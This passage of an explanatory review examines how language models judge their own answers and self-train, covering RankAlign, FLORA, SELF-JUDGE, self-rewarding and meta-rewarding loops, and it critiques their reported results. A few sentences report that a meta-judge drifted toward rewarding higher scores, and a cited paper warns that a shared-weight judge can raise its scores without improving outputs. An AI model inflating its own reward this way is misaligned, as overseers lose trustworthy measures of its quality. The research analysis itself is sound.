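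They also proposed a remedy, *consistency fine-tuning*, which is a form of self-training rather than transfer. The model answers questions and judges its answers, then trains on both the answers and the verdicts, using only the cases where the two roles agree. Over three rounds, the consistency of Alpaca-30B, a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA model, rose from 65% to 94%. After training on the same kind of data without filtering for agreement, consistency was 63%. Accuracy also improved on most of the six tasks even though no one supplied correct answers, presumably because an answer that both roles support is more likely to be right.

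However, a model can be consistent and still wrong, as when it answers "16" to 7 + 8 and then confirms that 7 + 8 = 16. Li and colleagues' results on addition and subtraction seem to contain many such cases. After three rounds, the model was consistent 96.5% of the time, but only 73% of its answers were correct. If both figures describe the same mix of questions, the judge must have approved a wrong answer to about a fifth of them. Between the first and third rounds, consistency on this task rose by 14 points while the judge's accuracy fell from 87% to 83%. Filtering by agreement can't remove an error that both roles share, and training on the remaining examples may reinforce it.

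### Moving the judge towards the generator

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025) defines the gap more strictly. Because a model assigns some probability to every possible answer, the paper compares the two roles across many candidate answers, measuring the correlation between the generator's log-odds for an answer and the judge's log-odds for "Yes". For example, when Gemma-2-2B completes the sentence "Olives are a kind of", its most likely next word is "fruit", but it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It readily agrees that poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as a completion.

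RankAlign raises this correlation by making the judge follow the generator. It takes two question-answer pairs, $w$ and $l$, where the generator gives the answer in $w$ the higher probability, and trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\big).$$

This resembles DPO, but DPO compares two answers to one prompt, while RankAlign compares the probability of one answer, "Yes", after two prompts. Across models and tasks, the correlation rose by 0.32 on average. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. Generator accuracy here is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct answer is always the model's most likely one and 50 if it is always second.

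| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Generator accuracy before | Generator accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Finding a synonym | 0.58 | 0.77 | 17.9 | Below 1 |
| Predicting the next word | 0.06 | 0.60 | 79.0 | 52.9 |
| Trivia questions | 0.19 | 0.57 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

The correlations for the last two tasks cover only correct answers. On trivia questions, the judge got worse too, accepting only 40% of correct answers, down from 64%. The generator and judge became much more consistent with each other but much less accurate.

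This loss trains only the probability of "Yes", so the damage to the generator must have come through the weights that the two roles share. Training a judge can therefore substantially change a model's answers, sometimes for the worse. RankAlign's loss has no reference model, which may have contributed. On the same two tasks, next-word prediction and trivia, the Llama models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested lost little accuracy.

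They also tried making the generator follow the judge. This closed the gap less, and it still cut Gemma's generator accuracy on trivia to 17.0.

### Moving the generator towards the judge

One reason for the difficulty is that a generator shouldn't give all correct answers the same probability. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same thing, and a good judge accepts both, but people say the first far more often. FLORA, the method in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), corrects for this before comparing the two roles.

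The correction comes from an idealized speaker who is unsure which answers are correct but never gives one it believes to be wrong. Let $p_V$ be its probability that answer $y$ is correct, and let $a$ be the average probability that it says $y$ when it believes $y$ is correct. Then it says $y$ with probability $p_G = p_V\,a$. If someone asks it for a *wrong* answer instead, it says $y$ with probability $p_{G'} = (1-p_V)\,b$, where $b$ is the average probability that it says $y$ when it believes $y$ is wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

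$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot \frac{b}{a}.$$

FLORA assumes that $b/a$ is close to 1, because common phrases are common in both situations. Suppose a model generates "heart attack" with probability 0.30 when asked for a correct answer and 0.003 when asked for a wrong one. For "myocardial infarction", the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001. "Heart attack" is 30 times as likely as "myocardial infarction" under either prompt, but each phrase is 100 times as likely when the model is asked for a correct answer as when it is asked for a wrong one, so a consistent judge should be about 99% sure that either is correct.

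The corrected score is $s(y) = \log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)$. A version that needs less computation instead subtracts the log-probability of the answer without any question. Training uses the loss $-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the answer the model's own judge rates higher. Where correctness labels exist, FLORA also trains the model to write the correct answers and give the correct verdicts.

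Part of the gap disappears without any training. For Gemma-2-9B on questions from IFEval, the raw generator score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time, only a little better than guessing. With the correction that needs less compute, it did so 81% of the time. In the main comparison, which applies a correction to every method, training with FLORA raised this figure from 78.2% to 85.1%, and the correlation between generator and judge from 0.36 to 0.63. For Gemma-4-31B on programming problems, FLORA raised the ranking figure from 72.9% to 94.2%. Ordinary supervised training with the labels reached 84.5%, so the judge's preferences appear to have helped. But with Qwen-3.5-9B on the same problems, supervised training reached 94.1% and the better version of FLORA only 88.9%.

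The judge's accuracy held steady or improved, which makes FLORA look safer than RankAlign. But the IFEval test had only 20 prompts, and all these figures measure how the generator scores a fixed set of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues say they do not demonstrate any effect on the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, which is the only answer most users would see.

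### When training changes the writing more than the taste

Ordinary post-training changes how a model writes without teaching it to judge, so it can be used to test whether learning to generate also changes how a model judges. *Learning to Self-Verify* claimed to find no transfer in this direction. Post-training also tends to make a model's writing more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked whether it also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it judges, which is a question of taste rather than accuracy.

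Seven models from two 7B families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote 1,389 very short stories from ten prompts. They included each family's base model and versions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each story's predictability was measured by its average surprisal per token under the other family's base model, with lower surprisal meaning more predictable text. Compared with stories from their own base models, surprisal was 7% to 9% lower for stories from the post-trained OLMo-2 models and 24% to 25% lower for those from the post-trained Zephyr models.

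Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders, and Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much its choice depended on predictability when length was held fixed. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point in the best estimate. These estimates are quite uncertain because there were only ten prompts, and the data are consistent with growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base judge started with a preference of about 2.5 points, so that preference could have doubled undetected.

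The stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so they differed in quality as well as predictability. A preference for predictable stories is only one part of how a model judges, and other parts did change. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training made the judges more sensitive to story length and to which story came first. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked which text was "more creative", both base models reliably chose a story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained judges did so reliably. Zephyr's supervised model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

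## What does a model gain by judging its own answers?

A model's verdicts may be useful for self-training and self-selection even if learning to judge doesn't improve its answers. Lee and colleagues tried both uses with SELF-JUDGE on Llama-2-7B. The answers improved a great deal, but most of the gain probably came from training on fresh samples, which a separate judge could also have labelled.

### Results on two datasets

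Lee and colleagues compared SELF-JUDGE with five other methods, all of which start from the ordinary supervised model. DPO trains offline on the dataset's preference pairs. RSO, the rejection-sampling method from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs sampled from the supervised model and labelled by a separate JSFT judge. ReST and RAFT train the model to imitate its own samples that a reward model scores highly. RLHF uses PPO with a reward model.

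| Method | Anthropic helpfulness: AlpacaEval wins | MT-Bench | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval wins | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 24.75% | 4.63 | 68.99% | 5.08 |
| DPO | 35.14% | 4.73 | 80.25% | 5.74 |
| RSO | 34.27% | 4.42 | 77.67% | 5.69 |
| ReST | 27.43% | 4.53 | 72.95% | 5.47 |
| RAFT | 32.50% | 4.43 | 71.08% | 5.32 |
| RLHF | 33.46% | 4.29 | 71.68% | 5.40 |
| SELF-JUDGE | 44.88% | 4.80 | 80.75% | 6.00 |

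On the Anthropic data, SELF-JUDGE won about 78 more of the 805 AlpacaEval questions than DPO, the next best method. The gap is around four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. SELF-JUDGE also started from a lower win rate, since its JSFT model won only 20.26% before self-training. On VicunaEval, where GPT-4 compares each model with the supervised one on 80 questions, SELF-JUDGE won 76.25% and the runner-up, RSO, won 64.38%. SELF-JUDGE's lead over DPO on MT-Bench is too small to mean much.

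On UltraFeedback, SELF-JUDGE's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval shrinks to four questions. It still leads by 0.26 points on MT-Bench, but that benchmark has far fewer questions.

Dataset quality may explain the difference. The preferred answers in the Anthropic pairs are weak. A JSFT model that imitated only those answers won 5.78% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, so offline DPO on this dataset largely teaches a model to tell weak answers from weaker ones. SELF-JUDGE replaces the dataset's answers with samples from a model that has also imitated the better "extra" answers. In UltraFeedback, the answers come from four other language models, and a model that imitates the preferred ones already wins 69% of the time, so there may be less to gain from replacing them. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

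They also did no hyperparameter search and evaluated only the last checkpoint. This may have hurt the RLHF baseline most, because PPO is known to be sensitive to its settings. On the Anthropic data, RLHF scored below the supervised model on MT-Bench, which suggests that the run didn't go well.

A win on AlpacaEval also doesn't mean an answer is more accurate. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. The DPO model answers in three short sentences. SELF-JUDGE's answer is about four times as long, and Lee and colleagues praise it for giving richer information, but it describes the comedy *Rush Hour* as a drama.

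### Where the gain comes from

SELF-JUDGE differs from offline DPO in its starting model, the source of its answers and the source of their labels. To separate the effects of some of these differences, Lee and colleagues also ran offline and off-policy training from the JSFT model. The table combines those runs with the DPO and RSO results above. All figures are AlpacaEval win rates on the Anthropic data.

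| Starting model | Before preference training | Offline | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.75% | 35.14% | 34.27% | Not run |
| JSFT | 20.26% | 28.57% | 32.03% | 44.88% |

SELF-JUDGE's 9.7-point lead over DPO in this table is the net effect of three changes. Starting from the JSFT model instead of the supervised one lowers the score by 6.6 points. Replacing the dataset's answers with samples from the starting model, labelled by the judge, raises it by 3.5 points. Then switching to fresh samples from the current model raises it by 12.9 points, more than the whole lead.

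The last step is the most informative because the starting model and the judge stay the same, but it changes both the age and the variety of the samples. Each run went through the prompts three times. On-policy training produced a new pair of answers for each prompt every time, while the fixed dataset supplied the same pair. The benefit could come from newer answers, more varied answers, or both, but in each case it comes from sampling during training.

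In the first step, with the same pairs and the same loss, offline DPO worked better when it started from the model that had not been trained to judge. This is evidence against the idea that judgment training prepares a model to learn from preferences.

### The missing control

The most useful experiment would fill the empty cell in the table by running on-policy DPO from the supervised model with an equally good separate judge. The frozen JSFT model could serve as that judge, as it did for RSO.

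SELF-JUDGE's judge is a frozen copy of the initial generator, so the two have the same weights only at the start of training. Storing that copy on another machine and calling it a separate judge would not change any verdict or update, so sharing weights during training can't explain the gain. The gain could come from the generator having started out as a judge, or from the two models' common origin, if that helps the judge assess the generator's answers especially well. A control with a separate judge therefore has to start from a different generator.

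In the two columns with both results, the supervised model scored higher, by 6.6 and 2.2 points. If the same were true on-policy, the control would score above 45% and beat SELF-JUDGE. A score well below 45% would be the first good evidence that a model benefits from judging its *own* answers.

The RLHF run doesn't fill the gap because, although it used fresh samples and started from the supervised model, it changed both the loss and the type of judge. A second control could train with DPO and pick the better of two samples using the reward model, which was nearly as accurate as the JSFT judge, without using that model for anything else.

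Even if the control tied with SELF-JUDGE, SELF-JUDGE would still use less memory. It needs two models in memory because the same model serves as the judge and the reference model, while the control needs three. Saving that memory would be useful, but it wouldn't show that self-judging makes better models.

### Fresh samples with a separate judge

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran on-policy DPO without self-judging. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and used an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to label the samples. Their "offline" training draws its samples once from the starting model, so Lee and colleagues would call it off-policy. The table gives win rates from two GPT-4 judges on a later version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length.

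| Training | GPT-4-1106 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| DPO, samples drawn once | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, sampling model updated every step | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Fresh samples added 30 points according to one judge and 23 according to the other. A gain as large as the 12.9 points SELF-JUDGE got from the same change is therefore quite possible without a model that judges itself. Sample reuse complicates the comparison, because with 1,000 prompts and up to 1,500 training steps, the first DPO run could reuse its samples about 47 times, while the other runs kept getting new ones.

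Updating the sampling model every ten steps worked almost as well as updating it every step. If that holds for SELF-JUDGE, it may not need to judge each new sample immediately, and a slower judge that reasons before giving a verdict could judge samples in small batches. DPO also did somewhat better than GRPO with the same reward model, so part of SELF-JUDGE's lead over RLHF may come from the loss rather than the judge.

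### Later comparisons with separate judges

Nobody appears to have published a replication of SELF-JUDGE or run the missing control. The closest later comparison is in *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In this method, a model writes eight answers to a prompt, reads them all together and scores each one, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. In the same training run, the model learns to rank labelled answers and to solve mathematics and coding problems that software can check. In the baseline, a separately trained, frozen reward model scores the answers in the same written format. The table gives AlpacaEval scores.

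| Starting model | Before | Separate reward model | Self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.61 | 42.24 | 44.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 14.53 | 39.38 | 42.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.75 | 36.77 | 39.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra reasoning training | 28.70 | 36.15 | 41.49 |

Self-judging beats the baseline in all four rows, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Most of these differences would be unconvincing alone, but together they suggest a modest advantage. The cause is less clear, because the self-judging model also trains on preference data that the baseline's generator isn't trained on, and its judge keeps changing while the baseline's is frozen.

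The judge may also have been better than the separate reward model. Lu and colleagues report RewardBench scores of 85.15 for their model and 83.55 for the reward model. But the 85.15 comes from a version that was never trained on open-ended prompts, not from the model that scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval.

That version learned to judge and to solve checkable problems, but its training did not use its verdicts on its own open-ended answers. Its AlpacaEval score was 31.43, ten points below the untrained model. Adding open-ended prompts, with the model's own scores as rewards, raised it to 44.84. So the improvement in open-ended answers came from using the verdicts, not from transfer from judging and checkable problems.

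Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found little gain from plain self-judging. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds of DPO, with new samples at the start of each round. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.65% to 10.74% when the model judged its own answers, and from 10.18% to 15.91% when an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, judged them.

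When the self-judging model in this experiment gave the two answers in a RewardBench pair different scores, it favored the better answer only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to judge from 2,000 examples, compared with 87,670 judgment questions for SELF-JUDGE. Labels that are close to random are unlikely to teach a model much, whichever model they come from.

Zhou and colleagues' method reached 24.92%, well ahead of the external reward model. The method compares the model's written verdict with the preference implied by DPO's log-ratios, trains the two to agree, and uses only the pairs on which they agree. It also relabels pairs at every training step and corrects the labels for length. The external reward model was used without any of these steps, so the result shows that careful self-judging can beat ordinary use of a separate judge, but not that a model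 judges its own answers better than any other judge could. A natural control would keep only the pairs on which Skywork and a second external judge agree.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that, with its method, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned almost as much from its own judgments as from those of much larger models, including one with 30 billion parameters. The four benchmarks covered medicine, science and research questions. This result makes it less likely that self-judging always needs a large model.

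### Why the judge's probability made a poor reward

Lee and colleagues also tested the judge token's probability as a reward in RLHF on the Anthropic data. The reward was the probability that a new answer $y$ was better than the dataset's preferred answer $y_w$.

| Source of the reward | Judge accuracy | AlpacaEval wins after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 66.11% | 33.46% |
| Judge trained only to compare | 66.49% | 26.18% |
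| JSFT judge, base answers | 68.32% | 29.63% |
| JSFT judge, base and extra answers | 67.84% | 28.46% |

The judge in the second row was as accurate as the reward model, but training on its rewards produced a model whose win rate was 7.3 points lower and barely above the supervised model's 24.75%. The difference therefore didn't come from accuracy, which depends only on which answer gets the higher probability. Reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher that probability is.

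Lee and colleagues blame poor calibration, but even perfectly calibrated probabilities would distort the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability is

$$P(y \succ y_w \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_w)\big),$$

and $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends. Suppose two samples have underlying scores 3 and 6 points above the preferred answer's. Their probabilities are 0.953 and 0.998, so a three-point difference in quality becomes a difference of 0.045 in reward. The same thing happens when both samples are much worse than the preferred answer. A reward model keeps the full three points.

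Converting a calibrated judge's probability to log-odds would undo this flattening, but Lee and colleagues used the probability itself. A reward that can't exceed 1 may also have been too small relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If all four runs used the same penalty, which seems likely without a hyperparameter search, the penalty would have constrained the runs with judges more than the run with the reward model.

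### A frozen judge or an updating one

Lee and colleagues also let the generator judge its own samples as it trained, instead of using the frozen copy as the judge. On the Anthropic data, this lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 44.88% to 42.38% and the MT-Bench score from 4.80 to 4.67. They conclude that a static judge performs better. The AlpacaEval difference is about 20 questions, or roughly one standard error, so it is just as reasonable to call the two equal. Self-training evidently didn't ruin the generator's ability to judge, even though nothing in the DPO loss is designed to preserve it.

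An updating judge may be riskier than a frozen one when its initial labels are bad. In a control experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted some of the labels that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers to safety prompts. They made the same first update in every case, then continued with either a frozen judge or an updating one. At a moderate level of corruption, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points over the next two rounds with the updating judge, but by only 0.1 with the frozen one. The first set of bad labels harmed both models, but the updating judge shared the damaged weights, so the damage also affected the next set of labels.

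In ordinary training, the decline can be milder. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes software agents that learn partly from their own comparisons of pairs of successful attempts. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked 200 comparisons against judgments by another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was moderate (macro-F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7) and somewhat lower at later checkpoints, but the agents kept improving at their tasks. Kimi K2.5 can also be wrong, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the agents' comparisons became less accurate.

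### Choosing among sixteen answers

After self-training on UltraFeedback, Lee and colleagues had each model write 16 answers per question and choose one by knockout tournament.

| Version of SELF-JUDGE | One answer | Best of 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 80.75% | 84.47% | 3.7 points |
| Judge with principles and rationales | 79.98% | 88.39% | 8.4 points |

The two versions wrote single answers of about the same quality, but the one with principles and rationales gained more than twice as much from choosing among its own answers. Its more accurate judging (84.0% against 80.5%) seems to help here. However, it also made four times as many judgments for each choice, because it judged every match under each of the four principles. Some of the extra gain may therefore come from averaging over more verdicts.

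As the number of samples grew, the judge with principles and rationales also picked shorter answers than the plain judge did, with fewer repeated four-word sequences. Its higher win rate is more impressive because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. In one example, a user asks for the parties to a recording contract. The plain judge chose an answer that lists both parties twice, while the other judge chose one that lists them once.

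The plain judge's training labels, which favoured the longer answer in a tie, may explain this.

On MT-Bench, selection added only 0.08 points for the plain version and 0.02 for the other. Some MT-Bench questions require the model to give its single most likely answer, so Lee and colleagues applied selection only to the rest.

Comparing SELF-JUDGE's 88.39% with DPO's 80.25% would be misleading, because SELF-JUDGE gets sixteen attempts and the DPO model gets one. A fairer comparison would have the reward model choose from 16 of the DPO model's answers. The reward model was almost as accurate as the plain judge, so we might expect a similar gain, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this. They do show that a self-trained model can choose well among its own answers.

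### Repeating the process

A self-trained model can still judge, so it can be the starting point for another round of training. Lee and colleagues repeated the process several times with the version that uses principles and rationales. The model's answers improved with each round, though the gains became smaller, and its ability to judge held steady.

Some of this leveling off is inevitable on AlpacaEval. A model that already wins about 80% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 can gain only about 20 more points, and a better answer doesn't raise the win rate if the previous one had already won. A stronger opponent would make it easier to see whether the answers had really stopped improving.

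*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) suggests another cause, in research on the method of Yuan and colleagues. Over successive rounds, the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers become more alike. The paper argues that this weakens the gradient of the DPO loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_l) - \rho(y_w)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

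The last bracket is the change that makes the preferred answer more likely minus the change that makes the rejected one more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, these changes nearly cancel and the model learns little from the pair.

Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened in SELF-JUDGE. If it did, the labels probably also got worse, because a judge that hasn't improved makes more mistakes when the answers are harder to tell apart.

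## Can judging and generating keep improving together?

If self-training also made a model a better judge, its next round of labels would be more accurate and would train it to generate even better responses. Yuan and colleagues hoped that repeating this could take a model beyond the human preferences it started with. SELF-JUDGE's repeated rounds didn't show this cycle, because the answers improved but the judging only held steady.

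Judging and generating can keep improving together only if the judge is right more often than wrong about the current generator's answers, which may be harder to tell apart than the answers the judge was trained on. Those answers also have to differ enough in quality for the generator to learn from comparing them. And training the generator has to improve the judge, or at least not make it worse. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a paper on image models, warns that when the two roles share weights, an update can raise the scores by changing the judge rather than by improving the images.

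A direct test would run the second round of training twice, once with labels from the updated judge and once with labels from the first-round judge, and compare the resulting generators. None of the four main loops below includes this test. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that within a single training run, a judge that kept updating did slightly worse than a frozen one.

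### Two rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues built the first well-known loop of this kind in 2024, with Llama 2 70B. Supervised training on answers and written evaluations gave them a model that could do both jobs. Each round then had five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five, three times over, and the software averages the scores.
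4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If all four averages are equal, the software drops the prompt.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

The scoring instructions tell the model to award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. If four answers average 3.3, 4.0, 4.3 and 4.0, the third becomes the preferred answer and the first becomes the rejected one.

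Yuan and colleagues count the supervised model as their first iteration, so their three iterations include two rounds of self-training. AlpacaEval 2, reported in the table below, replaces the baseline model text-davinci-003 with a stronger one, GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
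| After one round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

Both skills improved, but the evidence for the gain in judging is weak. The test data has about 190 prompts with roughly three ranked answers each, which makes perhaps 500 pairs. With that few pairs, each gain in agreement is about one standard error. Some other measures of judging stopped improving in the second round. The answers in this test also came from people, and Yuan and colleagues didn't measure how well the model judged its own latest answers, which is the accuracy the loop depends on.

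The answers also became more than twice as long, and these win rates are not corrected for length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models' answers, which is some reassurance, though people can favour long answers too. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 31.9% over the two rounds.

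The second round might have produced the same gain without a better judge, because it used 6,942 preference pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first, and started from a better generator. The contrast between good and bad answers does seem to matter. When Yuan and colleagues had the model imitate 11,254 answers it had given full marks, instead of learning from preference pairs, it did no better than the ordinary supervised model.

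### Training the judge on its own judgments

Self-rewarding trains the model to judge only in the initial supervised stage. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues argue that this is why its gains run out. They add a third role for the same model, the *meta-judge*, in which it compares two judgments of one answer and decides which follows the scoring instructions better.

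They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained it on Yuan and colleagues' evaluation examples, and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged every answer 11 times. They used the average scores to choose the preference pair for training the generator, much as before.

The software builds preference pairs for training the judge without human labels. It picks the answer whose 11 scores vary the most, because the judge is least certain about that answer. The meta-judge then compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders. If judgments in the first position win 70% of the time, a win from that position counts for 0.3 and a win from the second position counts for 0.7. The software converts the results into Elo ratings and pairs the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one for DPO.

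Wu and colleagues also wanted to stop the answers from growing longer. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, every answer that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

counts as one of the best, and the shortest of these becomes the preferred answer. With scores between 3 and 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, the threshold is 4.2, so a short answer with 4.3 beats a long one with 5. The rejected answer is the longest one in a similar band at the bottom. Setting $\rho$ to zero switches the rule off.

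The table shows the results after four rounds. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length. The self-rewarding row comes from Wu and colleagues' own run without a meta-judge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After training on evaluation examples | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| After four further rounds of self-rewarding | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| After four further rounds of meta-rewarding | 39.4% | 29.1% |

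Most of the headline rise from 22.9% to 39.4% comes from ordinary self-rewarding. The meta-judge adds about four points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8 on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points.

Even those four points may not come from better judging. After three rounds, the two methods were almost level on AlpacaEval 2, at 35.5% with the meta-judge and 34.9% without it. The gap appeared in the fourth round, which trained only the generator. The two runs also used different values of $\rho$ in the length rule. From the second round on, the meta-rewarding run used values between 0.32 and 0.4, while the self-rewarding run used zero until the fourth round, then 0.1. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in that last round improved the self-rewarding model only to 35.8%, but Wu and colleagues don't report a run with matching settings throughout.

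Wu and colleagues also tried an outside judge, a 34-billion-parameter reward model called Starling. When Starling chose the pairs for training the generator in the first round, the result was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself. They suspect that Starling favours long answers. The comparison supports self-judging, but it covers only one reward model and one round.

The judging results are less encouraging than the win rates. The human columns in the table show each judge's agreement with people's rankings of answers. For the GPT-4 columns, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers written by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 then compared those two answers.

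| Rounds completed | Humans, self-rewarding | Humans, meta-rewarding | GPT-4, self-rewarding | GPT-4, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

With the meta-judge, agreement with people peaked after two rounds and then fell back to where it had started. Agreement with GPT-4 ended about three points higher, but the ordinary self-rewarding judge, which had no training on judgments, caught up by the fourth round. Wu and colleagues suggest that the later models' answers had become too unlike the human-written answers used to test agreement with people. That could explain the fall in agreement with people, but not why the ordinary judge agreed with GPT-4 equally well.

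The meta-judge quickly became more biased. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. When the scores were the same, its preference for whichever judgment came first rose from 48% to 88%. By then it was mostly training the judge to give higher scores, and the average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after the second round.

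### Comparing single steps in mathematics

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model compare possible next steps in a mathematical solution instead of scoring the whole solution. A score for the whole solution doesn't show where an error lies, and it may also be unreliable. In their test, GPT-4o agreed with people 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions and 88% of the time when it compared two possible next steps.

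They used two models from the Qwen2.5-Math series. Before the loop, they trained each on 28,889 worked solutions and about 4,200 comparisons of steps. To label the comparisons, they used OpenAI's o1, which also wrote the explanations, and a separate reward model that they had trained on an existing dataset of marked reasoning steps. They kept only the comparisons on which o1 and the reward model agreed.

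In each round, the model solves problems one step at a time. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest become a preference pair for DPO, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six candidates have the same number of wins, the software discards the previous step and tries again from there.

The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. In the baseline, the model scores whole solutions with Yuan and colleagues' instructions.

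| Model size | What the model judges | Before self-training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole solutions, by score | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B | Single steps, by comparison | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B | Whole solutions, by score | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B | Single steps, by comparison | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, dominate the averages that make judging steps look much better. About four fifths of the 72B model's gain comes from solving eight more of those 70 problems, and the baseline's decline at the same size amounts to three problems. The 7B result is more convincing because accuracy on MATH, a much larger benchmark, rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with step judging and only from 69.0% to 70.2% with whole-solution judging.

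The baseline differs from the method in two ways, because it judges whole solutions instead of single steps and uses scores instead of comparisons. Testing a version that compares whole solutions in pairs would show how much of the gain comes from judging single steps.

Judging didn't improve. On 500 held-out comparisons, the 7B judge's accuracy went from 92.8% to 92.2% over the three rounds, and the 72B judge's was 95.6% both before and after. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe an upward trend in both judging and generating, but these figures don't show one for judging. Generation evidently improved for three rounds without the judge becoming more accurate.

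The judge's preferences may also have changed how the model writes. On MATH, the 72B model's average number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length, so the solutions stayed about equally long. The paper interprets the longer steps as better reasoning, but they could equally reflect a judge that favors long steps. With such a judge, a model can win the comparison by putting more work into each step, without reasoning any better.

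### Labelled preferences throughout training

Lu and colleagues designed URPO assuming that a judge needs outside labels throughout training. Its batches therefore mix ranked answers and checkable problems with open-ended prompts, for which the model writes eight answers and scores them itself.

For the ranked answers, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big].$$

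Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is the answer's place in the correct ranking, with higher numbers for better answers. Each pair of answers adds 1 if the model's scores put it in the right order, −1 if they put it in the wrong order, and 0 if they are equal.

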